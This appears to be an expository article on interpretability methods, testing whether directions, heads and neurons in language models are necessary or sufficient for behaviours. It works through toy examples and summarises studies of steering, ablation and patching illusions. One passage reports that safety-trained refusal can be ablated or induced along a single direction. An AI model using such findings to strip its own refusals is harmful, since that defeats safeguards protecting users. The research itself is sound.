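Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a later layer makes the model output a clarifying question whenever the reading of v = (0.6, 0.8) is above 1. On prompt A the activation is (4, 2), so the reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 and the model outputs a clarifying question. On prompt B the activation is (−0.8, 0.6), so the reading is 0 and the model outputs a direct answer.

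- Ablating v on prompt A subtracts 4v, or (2.4, 3.2), and leaves (1.6, −1.2). The reading is now 0 and the model stops asking, so v was necessary.
- Steering with α = 5 on prompt B adds (3, 4) and gives (2.2, 4.6). The reading is now 5 and the model asks, so v was sufficient.

These are single-prompt versions of Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, but researchers must again choose the "off" value. Some set the reading to its average instead of zero. The average over A and B is 2, which is above the threshold, so the model would ask on both prompts and v would look unnecessary.

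### Directions that predict without causing

Researchers often find candidate directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activation. The weights of the probe define a direction. In the example, three different directions separate prompt A from prompt B perfectly:

| Direction | Its reading on A | Its reading on B | Reading of v on A after ablating the direction | Reading of v on B after steering by 5 |
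|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| w = (1, 0) | 4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 3 |
| u = (0.8, −0.6) | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The model outputs a question whenever the reading of v is above 1. Direction u is at right angles to v, so changing u has no effect, although a probe could use u without making an error. Direction w overlaps with v. Steering along w makes the model output a question, but ablating w doesn't stop it from doing so, so w is sufficient but not necessary.

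Steering is an easy test to pass. Adding αw to an activation changes the reading of v by α(w·v), so any direction w that overlaps even slightly with v will pass if α is large enough. A steering result therefore means little unless it is compared with steering along other directions at the same strength.

Because directions overlap, intervening on one concept also disturbs others. A model with more concepts than dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derive a bound on this disturbance that grows with the square of the intervention's strength and with the average squared dot product between directions. They trained a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features with a penalty on overlap, then adapted the language model Gemma 2 2B to work with it. Swapping the feature for one first name with another then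 interfered less with the model's arithmetic. But they had to alter the model, so the result doesn't show how cleanly researchers can intervene on an ordinary one.

### One behaviour direction, with controls

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, August 2026) reports both tests on a single direction in Llama-3.3-70B. The prompts asked for something mildly at odds with the values that developers usually train into models, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. On 42 of 100 prompts, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The direction is the average activation just before those responses minus the average just before the others, scaled to length 1.

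A probe predicted the behaviour with 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72%. The first probe presumably relied partly on the ambiguity of the prompts, which any competent model would represent.

For the ablation test, Jalal-Kamali computed the direction from half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows how many of 50 responses were clarifying questions:

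| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Behaviour direction ablated | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 | 23 |

The counts for individual prompts are more informative than the totals. In the first test, the model stopped asking on 14 of the 21 prompts and started asking on 2 others. In the second, it stopped on 18 of 23 and started on none. If ablation defines "off", the probability of necessity is 0.67 in the first test and 0.78 in the second. The direction accounts for most, but not all, of the behaviour.

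The random control is a weak comparison because ablating a random direction removes very little of an activation. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, so the component along a random direction is typically only about one ninetieth of an activation's length. Even so, the control changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. A stricter control would ablate an unrelated direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the behaviour direction.

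In the steering test, the share of clarifying questions rose steadily with the strength:

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The median activation had a length of 12.1, so the strongest settings added a vector about as long as the median activation. The responses stayed fluent even at these settings. Jalal-Kamali did not steer along random directions, so the evidence that this direction is special comes mainly from the ablation.

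The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A different fitting method separated the held-out prompts about as well, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29. Accurate prediction was therefore weak evidence of which direction the model uses.

### Why the layer matters

Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. Ablating a direction at every layer tests whether the model needs it at all, while ablating it at one layer tests whether the model depends on the information passing through that layer.

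Srivastav used the single-layer version in *Steering the Language Axis* (August 2026). For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav found a direction that separates English from Chinese text, then ablated it while the model was writing Chinese. Without ablation, 89% of the characters were Chinese. Ablating the direction at early and middle layers barely changed that share, but ablating it at the last of the 24 layers cut the share to 17.6%, and the model wrote mostly English.

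Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English, not as proof that the direction is strictly necessary. Because the ablation set the reading to its average over English and Chinese sentences, the result may show only which language the model defaults to when the signal is ambiguous. The null results could mean that the model doesn't use the direction in early layers, or that other directions carry the same information and allow later layers to restore it.

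Steering from Chinese to English worked across a much wider range of layers. At layer 18, for example, it cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.3%. So a direction can be sufficient to change the language at layers where removing it has little effect.

### How strong is too strong?

Knocking out a head simply turns it off, but steering has an adjustable strength and can push a reading far beyond any value the model produces by itself. Srivastav measured strength in units of the average distance between the two languages, so a strength of 1 is a natural-sized change. In one setting, a strength of 1 turned Spanish output entirely into Chinese. In another, a strength of 5 turned English output 99.4% Chinese, while a random push of the same length produced only 2.7%. The second effect is clearly specific to the direction, but it required a change five times the natural size.

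Strong steering can also produce the target behaviour while destroying everything else. Srivastav gave the model 200 multiple-choice science questions:

| | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

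Strong steering is the best method in the table if the methods are judged only by language. A claim that a direction is sufficient should therefore specify what else the intervention must preserve.

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, add a third requirement, specificity: random interventions must not have the same effect. They looked for autoencoder features that were active when Gemma-2-9B solved a maths problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. In one test, they added those features while the model worked in the other language. In another, they suppressed them while it worked in English, where its accuracy without any intervention was 56.9%.

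| Other language | Accuracy without steering | With chosen features added | With random features added | English accuracy, chosen features suppressed | English accuracy, random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 48.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| Korean | 49.2% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 50.2% | 55.1% |
| Vietnamese | 48.2% | 51.8% | 52.3% | 52.1% | 55.5% |

The test had 311 problems, so the gain in Thai amounts to three problems. In Vietnamese, random features helped slightly more than the chosen ones. Without the random-feature control, a gain of 3.5 points would have looked like good evidence of sufficiency. The suppression results are more convincing, at least for the Korean and Vietnamese sets. Song and colleagues use "necessary" and "sufficient" only as labels for these measured effects and disclaim any stronger counterfactual meaning.

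### Sufficient far more often than necessary

The November 2026 study *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* applied both tests to the same examples. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, saw a national flag and had to name the country's capital. The researchers kept only flags for which the model was right with the flag and wrong with a plain grey image. They then chose a set of directions related to the country and exchanged the readings between the two runs:

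- Necessity: in the run with the flag, replace the readings with those from the grey image. The directions are necessary if the answer becomes wrong.
- Sufficiency: in the run with the grey image, restore the readings from the flag. The directions are sufficient if the answer becomes right.

With the largest set of directions, restoring the readings recovered about 85% of the answers, but the directions were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples. So in about 70% of examples, the country directions could supply the answer, but the model could still give it without them. The researchers suggest that other components also support the original answers. An OR gate would produce this pattern. There were at most 50 flags, so 15% is no more than seven or eight examples.

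The two tests compare different pairs of runs, as noising and denoising do, so the 15% is not Pearl's PNS. If we treat the flag runs and the grey runs as equal halves of one population, PNS is the average of the necessity and sufficiency rates, which is at least (0.15 + 0.85)/2 = 0.5.

When the researchers repeated the tests on nine models from three families, necessity fell as the models grew. Sufficiency rose with size in two families and fell in the third. Larger models may have more alternative routes to the answer. But the researchers used at most 25 directions per concept in every model, and these may capture a smaller share of the relevant information in a larger model.

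The study also gives a real example of directions that help read a concept but often fail to control it. The researchers translated activations into ranked lists of words. Directions for forms of a country's name, such as "Canada" and "Canadian", covered more of the top ten words than directions chosen to reconstruct the country-specific part of the activation. But when the researchers tried to change the model's answer for the capital from Ottawa to Canberra, and made similar swaps for other countries, the name directions succeeded less than half the time. As few as five reconstruction directions per country succeeded nearly every time. The direction for "maple" had a large weight in the reconstruction for Canada, although the word ranked only 116th in the list.

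### Minimality for subspaces

If one direction isn't enough, researchers can ablate or steer within a subspace spanned by several. In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, proposed a measure of how many directions a behaviour needs. Let S_add(k) be the share of responses that show the behaviour and remain coherent after steering in a k-dimensional subspace. Let S_abl(k) be the share that no longer show it and remain coherent after ablating the subspace. The steering dimensionality is the smallest t that gives reliable control and meets two conditions:

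- monotonicity: S_add(k+1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k+1) ≥ S_abl(k) for every k below t;
- saturation: S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t) for every k above t.

This resembles the strictest kind of circuit minimality, which requires the smallest circuit that works, but it counts dimensions instead of components. It also includes necessity, because the subspace has to pass the ablation test as well as the steering test.

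In the two models tested, refusals that result from safety training had a steering dimensionality of 1. Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as when a model has been told to decline every request. In one model, the results for general refusal largely levelled off after three dimensions even though ablation was still ineffective, so levelling off alone is not evidence that a subspace captures the behaviour.

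If a test succeeds with k dimensions, then k are enough, but a failure shows only that the subspaces tried were inadequate. Knowing how many dimensions are enough also doesn't identify a unique direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that several distinct directions controlled safety refusals about equally well. Since overlapping directions can pass the same tests, their result doesn't establish that the model has several separate mechanisms for refusing.

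### Effects through a dormant pathway

Researchers can avoid unnatural steering strengths by taking the reading from another prompt. If p is the current reading and p′ the reading on the other prompt, patching along v gives

h′ = h + (p′ − p)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can mislead. They consider two kinds of direction that play no part in a behaviour. A disconnected direction varies between prompts but has no effect on the output. A dormant direction could affect the output but hardly varies between prompts. A direction halfway between the two varies because of its disconnected component and affects the output because of its dormant component, so patching it can change the behaviour even though neither component normally plays a part in it.

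Their example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2h2 + h3. Unit h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the signal. The table shows a run with x = 1 after patches from a run with x = 5:

| Patch | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h1 and h2, both in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
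| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch has exactly the effect expected from the direction that represents x, but it works through a hidden pathway, unit h2, which is 0 on every natural input. Patching both units in full has no effect.

The ablation test does not expose the problem either. When x = 5, ablating the same direction changes the hidden units to 2.5, −2.5 and 5, and the output falls to 0. The direction looks necessary because the ablation pushes the dormant unit to a value that cancels the real signal.

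Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-Inhibition Heads signal to the Name Movers which of the two name positions to avoid. An MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. In both this MLP and the residual stream after it, the researchers used gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. To check for the illusion, they removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. In the table, 100% means that the patch eliminated the logit difference, and higher values mean that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

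| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test. MLPs have many disconnected dimensions that can produce the illusion. This one compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

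### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats such effects as facts about how networks represent information. Natural activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and later layers need not use all of that variation. A good representation can therefore have a disconnected part.

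They also argue that the check for the illusion would reject h3, the unit that clearly carries the signal in the example. Removing the disconnected part of h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and after rescaling, the output reaches 5. But the misleading direction then reaches 5 as well, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part makes both directions the same. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. In this example, at least, the check doesn't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related point: rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer would make the misleading direction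 the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues are also unimpressed by the GPT-2 result, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions. They note that the logit measure can show a 50% reduction when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning, but GPT-2 initially gives the right name much higher odds, about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

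Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Training on a single pair may find a direction that produces the desired answer for that pair but would probably not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

The two groups disagree less about the MLP. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and concluded that the MLP's activations contain hardly any information about the order of the names. They traced that information mainly to the attention heads of the same layer. A direction across the layer's combined attention output produced the intended answer about 48% of the time, while a direction within any single head's output never did.

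## When necessity and sufficiency disagree in measured circuits

A set of components can pass one of the two tests, necessity or sufficiency, and fail the other badly. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, found an example in three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A typical question was "Is the dog above or below the table?", and each image was paired with another in which the two objects had swapped places.

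They first ranked the attention heads by denoising them one at a time, with the partner image as the corrupted input. They then tested the top-ranked heads as a group, using averages as the reference values. They measured necessity by removing the group, and sufficiency with a faithfulness test that knocked out all other heads in the language part of the model.

The table gives the number of heads that Stöhr and colleagues had to remove before less than 10% of the logit difference was left. The numbers are medians over twelve datasets.

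| | Gemma3-4B | Ministral3-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the language part | 272 | 832 | 1,152 |
| Removed from the top of the ranking | 1 (0.4%) | 7 (0.8%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Removed in random order | 91 (33%) | 208 (25%) | 576 (50%) |

The number of heads ranged from 6 to 9 in Ministral and from 6 to 27 in InternVL. It reached 31 in Gemma on one dataset, but Gemma performed at chance level there, so its performance had little room to fall.

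The same heads failed the sufficiency test. The score rose above one half only when 71% to 100% of the heads were running. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation involves most of the model. But random orderings gave much the same result (70% to 100%), so the test gives almost no evidence about which heads handle spatial relations. Only attention heads move information between positions, so replacing nearly all of them probably also stops the model from processing the question, whatever its topic.

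The ranking may have made the disagreement worse, because denoising one head at a time misses heads that each contribute a little. Except on one task where Gemma performed at chance, no single head in the image-processing part of the model restored more than 5% of the answer. Restoring that part's entire output brought back 98% to 100%. If the early heads in the language part also each contribute a little, the top-ranked heads are a bottleneck that the model needs but that has no information to pass on when the earlier heads are off.

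### Six neurons that pass both tests

Also in November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, reported a much smaller set that passes both tests. After the word "an", a language model should predict a word that starts with a vowel sound. In Llama-3.1-8B, six MLP neurons in six different layers promote such words. Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", set various neurons to zero at that last token, and measured the KL divergence from the model's original prediction:

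| Neurons set to zero | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| Six random neurons | Mostly near 0 |
| All neurons in the same six layers, except four | 3.15 |
| All neurons in the same six layers, except those four and the six | 0.053 |

The researchers always kept the four exceptions because these neurons matter on so many kinds of prompt. With those four kept, six neurons can replace 86,016 on these prompts.

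But this test is much easier than the one for spatial relations, because all the attention heads, the MLPs in the other 26 layers and everything at earlier tokens kept running. Shilov and colleagues therefore claim sufficiency only "within" particular layers. They also require that removing those layers' neurons substantially changes the prediction, because if six layers contributed nothing to it, any neurons in them would count as sufficient.

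Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. Presumably some of the other neurons in those layers favour words that don't fit "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

The group of six neurons is necessary, but no single neuron in it is. With the rest of the six layers still set to zero, removing any one of these neurons left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. One pair did almost as well as all six (0.07), so the group is far from the smallest that would pass. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

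The "an" neurons are also a favourable case. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of up to 128 neurons that pass both tests, and found one for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The 10.3% includes prompts where the group accounts for only one layer. It drops to 3.3% when the group must account for at least twelve layers.

### Sufficient in what sense?

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that three groups of heads in Llama3-70B pass both tests. Each prompt gave two triples of random tokens that followed the same rule, and the model had to complete a third. After "cup road cup" and "leaf nine leaf", for example, "pen dog" should continue with "pen". Under the other rule, in which the second token repeats, the correct answer would be "dog". The model was right 95%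 of the time.

In Yang and colleagues' account, the three groups of heads work in sequence. Early heads label each token by its role in the pattern, middle heads predict which role comes next, and late heads fetch the token with that role. To test necessity, they knocked out the heads of each type in order of measured effect, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead knocked out the least effective heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head to get the same result. They used only 20 prompts for these tests and another 20 to measure each head's effect.

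The paper's evidence for sufficiency comes from copying activations between prompts. For the early and middle heads, the two prompts follow different rules but have the same answer. "Pen dog" under the first rule and "dog pen" under the second both continue with "pen". If a head carries the rule, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should push the model towards "dog", which is not the right answer to either prompt. Copying had this effect for a small number of heads.

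This tests what a head represents, but it doesn't show that the heads can do the task by themselves. Yang and colleagues call the heads sufficient because changing their outputs changes the answer predictably, but they measured this for one head at a time, with the rest of the model running. They say no group could work alone, because each later group uses the previous group's output. Gemma's top head would count as sufficient by this standard, since restoring it alone recovered the whole answer.

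Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, prefer this kind of test because a faithfulness test would have required them to disable everything outside the circuit, which they found hard to define, especially when the circuit is a single component. They study how Pythia models match a verb to its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is", and call a set of components sufficient if copying its activations from "The keys to the cabinet" moves the model's preference to "are". In Pythia-1b, 18 neurons and one head carry most of the signal. When the researchers tracked the circuit's size during training, they required a score of only 50% on each test.

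*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) applied both tests to a more practical task, in which Qwen3-14B read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from 5,651 candidates. The first letter of a code indicates a broad area of medicine. Replacing the outputs of 8 of the model's 1,600 heads with averages removed 62% of its preference for the letter it had chosen. Copying the same 8 outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% as much of that preference as copying all 1,600 did. Eight random heads had no effect in either test. The tests concern the model's own choices, which often differed from the correct codes.

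| Study | Set tested | How the researchers tested sufficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stöhr and colleagues | 1, 7 or 12 heads | Disabled all other heads in the language part | Fails |
| Shilov and colleagues | 6 neurons | Disabled nearly all other neurons in six layers, at one token | Passes |
| Yang and colleagues | Single heads from three groups | Copied their outputs into another prompt | Passes |
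| Yao and colleagues | 18 neurons and 1 head | Copied their activations into another prompt | Passes |
| Saha Roy | 8 heads | Copied their outputs into another prompt | 67% |

The sets pass when most of the network keeps running. An invented model shows how a single head can produce all of these results. A reader head detects whether the answer is "left" or "right" and sends 1 or −1 to a writer head in a later layer. The writer multiplies this by 3, which gives the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right". Both heads output 0 on average. On a prompt whose answer is "left":

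| Intervention | Score | Conclusion about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| Replace the writer's output with its average | 0 | Necessary |
| Replace everything else in the writer's layer | 3 | Sufficient within its layer |
| Copy the writer's output from a "right" prompt | −3 | Sufficient to switch the answer |
| Replace every other head in the model | 0 | Not sufficient alone |

Copying activations between prompts with opposite answers also overlaps with the necessity test. The run that turns "left" into "right" is noising if the behaviour being studied is answering "left", and denoising if it is answering "right". Yao and colleagues avoid counting the same run twice by using averages to test necessity. But the two measures still always agree if a component's average lies halfway between its two values and contributions add linearly. For example, if the component supplies a third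 of the score, replacing it with its average removes a third of the score, and copying in its opposite value moves the score a third of the way to the opposite answer. Passing both tests then adds little to passing one.

### Damage that is not specific to the behaviour

The main fuse in a house is necessary for the lamp, but also for the fridge and the heating. Some components of a language model are necessary in this way, because nearly everything the model does depends on them. A separate test of specificity compares the effect on the behaviour of interest with the effect on other behaviours. (Song and colleagues used the same word for a comparison with random interventions.)

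Saha Roy found many such components. At points in the model's reasoning where it wasn't choosing a code, 309 heads still had a significant positive effect on the score of a random letter, and 282 had a negative one. Saha Roy therefore ranked heads by their effect on real choices minus their effect at these other points. The table compares the top and bottom of this ranking for the first letter of a code. A loss above 1 means the model no longer prefers the letter it had chosen.

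| Heads | Preference lost when removed | Preference restored in another patient's run |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Bottom 8 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Top 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Bottom 100 | 1.57 | −0.33 |
| Random 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Removing the bottom hundred heads did as much damage as removing the top hundred, even though copying the bottom heads to another run made the choice less likely. Saha Roy attributes the damage to heads with large general effects. A comparison with random heads would not have exposed the problem, because removing a hundred random heads did almost nothing.

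In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a score. They start with a scaled version of the removal test, which they call kill:

kill(C) = (m(M) − m(M \ C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

As in the normalised faithfulness score, m is the average logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every candidate head patched. Kill is 0 if removing the circuit changes nothing, and 1 if it does as much damage as removing all the heads. Net then subtracts the damage to other tasks:

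net(C) = min(1, kill(C)) − the average of max(0, kill_j(C)) over the other tasks j.

Suppose removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.7, 0.5, 0 and −0.4 on four others. The improvement on the last task counts as 0, so the average damage to the other tasks is 0.3 and the net is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Removing every head gives a kill of 1 on all tasks and a net of 0, so a circuit with a negative net is less specific than the whole set of heads.

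Each measure depends on the circuit's size, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues summarise it with a circuit recognition score:

CRS = Σ w_i min(1, h(ℓ_i)) / Σ w_i.

Here h(ℓ) is the faithfulness, kill or net of the top ℓ heads, and the weight w_i is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. For kill and net, the sizes run from 1 to about 25 heads, so the range from 1 to 5 counts about as much as the range from 5 to 25. If kill jumped from 0 to 1 at the fifth head, the CRS would be about 0.5, while an unweighted average over the sizes would be 0.84. Values above 1 are counted as 1, so overshoot doesn't change the score.

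The tests covered several ranking methods on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. EAP-IG estimates patching effects from gradients. The table below gives recognition scores, with the lowest of the fifteen results in the last column.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
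| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Matryoshka Attribution, the method that led the MIB leaderboard, was nearly as faithful on average as the best methods, and its lowest faithfulness score (0.42) was higher than any other method's lowest. But its net was slightly negative in at least one case. EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks in Qwen3, but its net was negative on three. EAP-IG selected many of the same heads for different tasks. On average, 28% of the heads selected for either of two tasks were selected for both, compared with 12% for noising one head at a time.

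Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace part of the difference to what each method optimises. Matryoshka Attribution learns by patching everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while their own method patches the circuit itself, as kill does. Their method was barely better than noising single heads when it used one setting per model, so the new measures are more useful here than the new method.

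Net depends heavily on the choice of other tasks. One of the five tasks is induction, and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small contains induction heads. Removing that circuit should therefore damage induction, so net penalises a correct account of the circuit. Low specificity is a serious defect if the aim is to switch off one behaviour, but it matters less for explanation, because a head that serves many tasks can still be part of the cause of each.

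### How often do claims go beyond the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. They placed the method and wording of each claim on Pearl's three levels. An ablation, for example, provides evidence at the level of intervention, but they read "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim because the phrase suggests that no other circuit would do. In one case study, they argue that showing "changing these components changes the behaviour" does not establish either the necessity or the uniqueness implied by "these components are the mechanism".

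Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one level too high, but 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high, typically because a paper reported a probe's accuracy and wrote that the model "encodes" something. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of such overstated claims, 64%. The problem was as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

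These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main classifications under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus, then repeated them from fixed instructions, and their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus itself found only 42% this time. Agreement among the seven, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.56 for the size of the gap between claim and evidence. It was also 0.56 for the wording of claims, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement on how confident to be was close to chance, at 0.11.

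The result also depends on how the coders read ordinary phrases. Reclassifying twelve claims that rested only on conventional wording, such as "the circuit", lowered the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues code "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, yet their checklist for other researchers classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. They also count a gap when a paper reports an ablation and calls the component necessary, although a rerun can settle such a claim if it concerns only activations on the tested prompts.

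Joshi and colleagues say that the audit measures the risk of misreading, not whether the findings are wrong. Yang and colleagues' work on abstract rules illustrates that risk. They write that their three-stage architecture is "both necessary and sufficient" for the task. A reader could easily conclude that the heads can do the task alone, which nobody tested.

### Is useful control enough?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs such strong claims. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach: researchers should choose test tasks that stand in for an important goal and judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, a component that gives useful control is valuable even if it isn't the only mechanism or a complete one.

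The work on spatial relations supports this, because heads that had completely failed the sufficiency test were still a good place to intervene. Stöhr and colleagues took the 1, 7 or 12 heads that had passed the necessity test and amplified the part of their output that separates the two possible answers. Average accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, which was already right 96.5% of the time. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce these gains. Average F1 scores on general questions about images fell by less than 2 points.

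Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if the method has found something that also matters outside that task. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when somebody rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. If researchers know which alternative explanations their evidence leaves open, they can predict such failures instead of discovering them after release. Joshi and colleagues accept that weaker evidence may be enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical uses.

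The steering results don't answer this objection, because Stöhr and colleagues fitted and tested the intervention on two halves of the same datasets. But a pragmatist could try the intervention on new kinds of images without first establishing a unique mechanism. Finding a unique mechanism wouldn't remove the need for such tests, since a model may use a different mechanism on unfamiliar inputs. The case for stronger causal claims is best where researchers can't test an intervention under the relevant conditions in advance and need some other reason to expect it to keep working.
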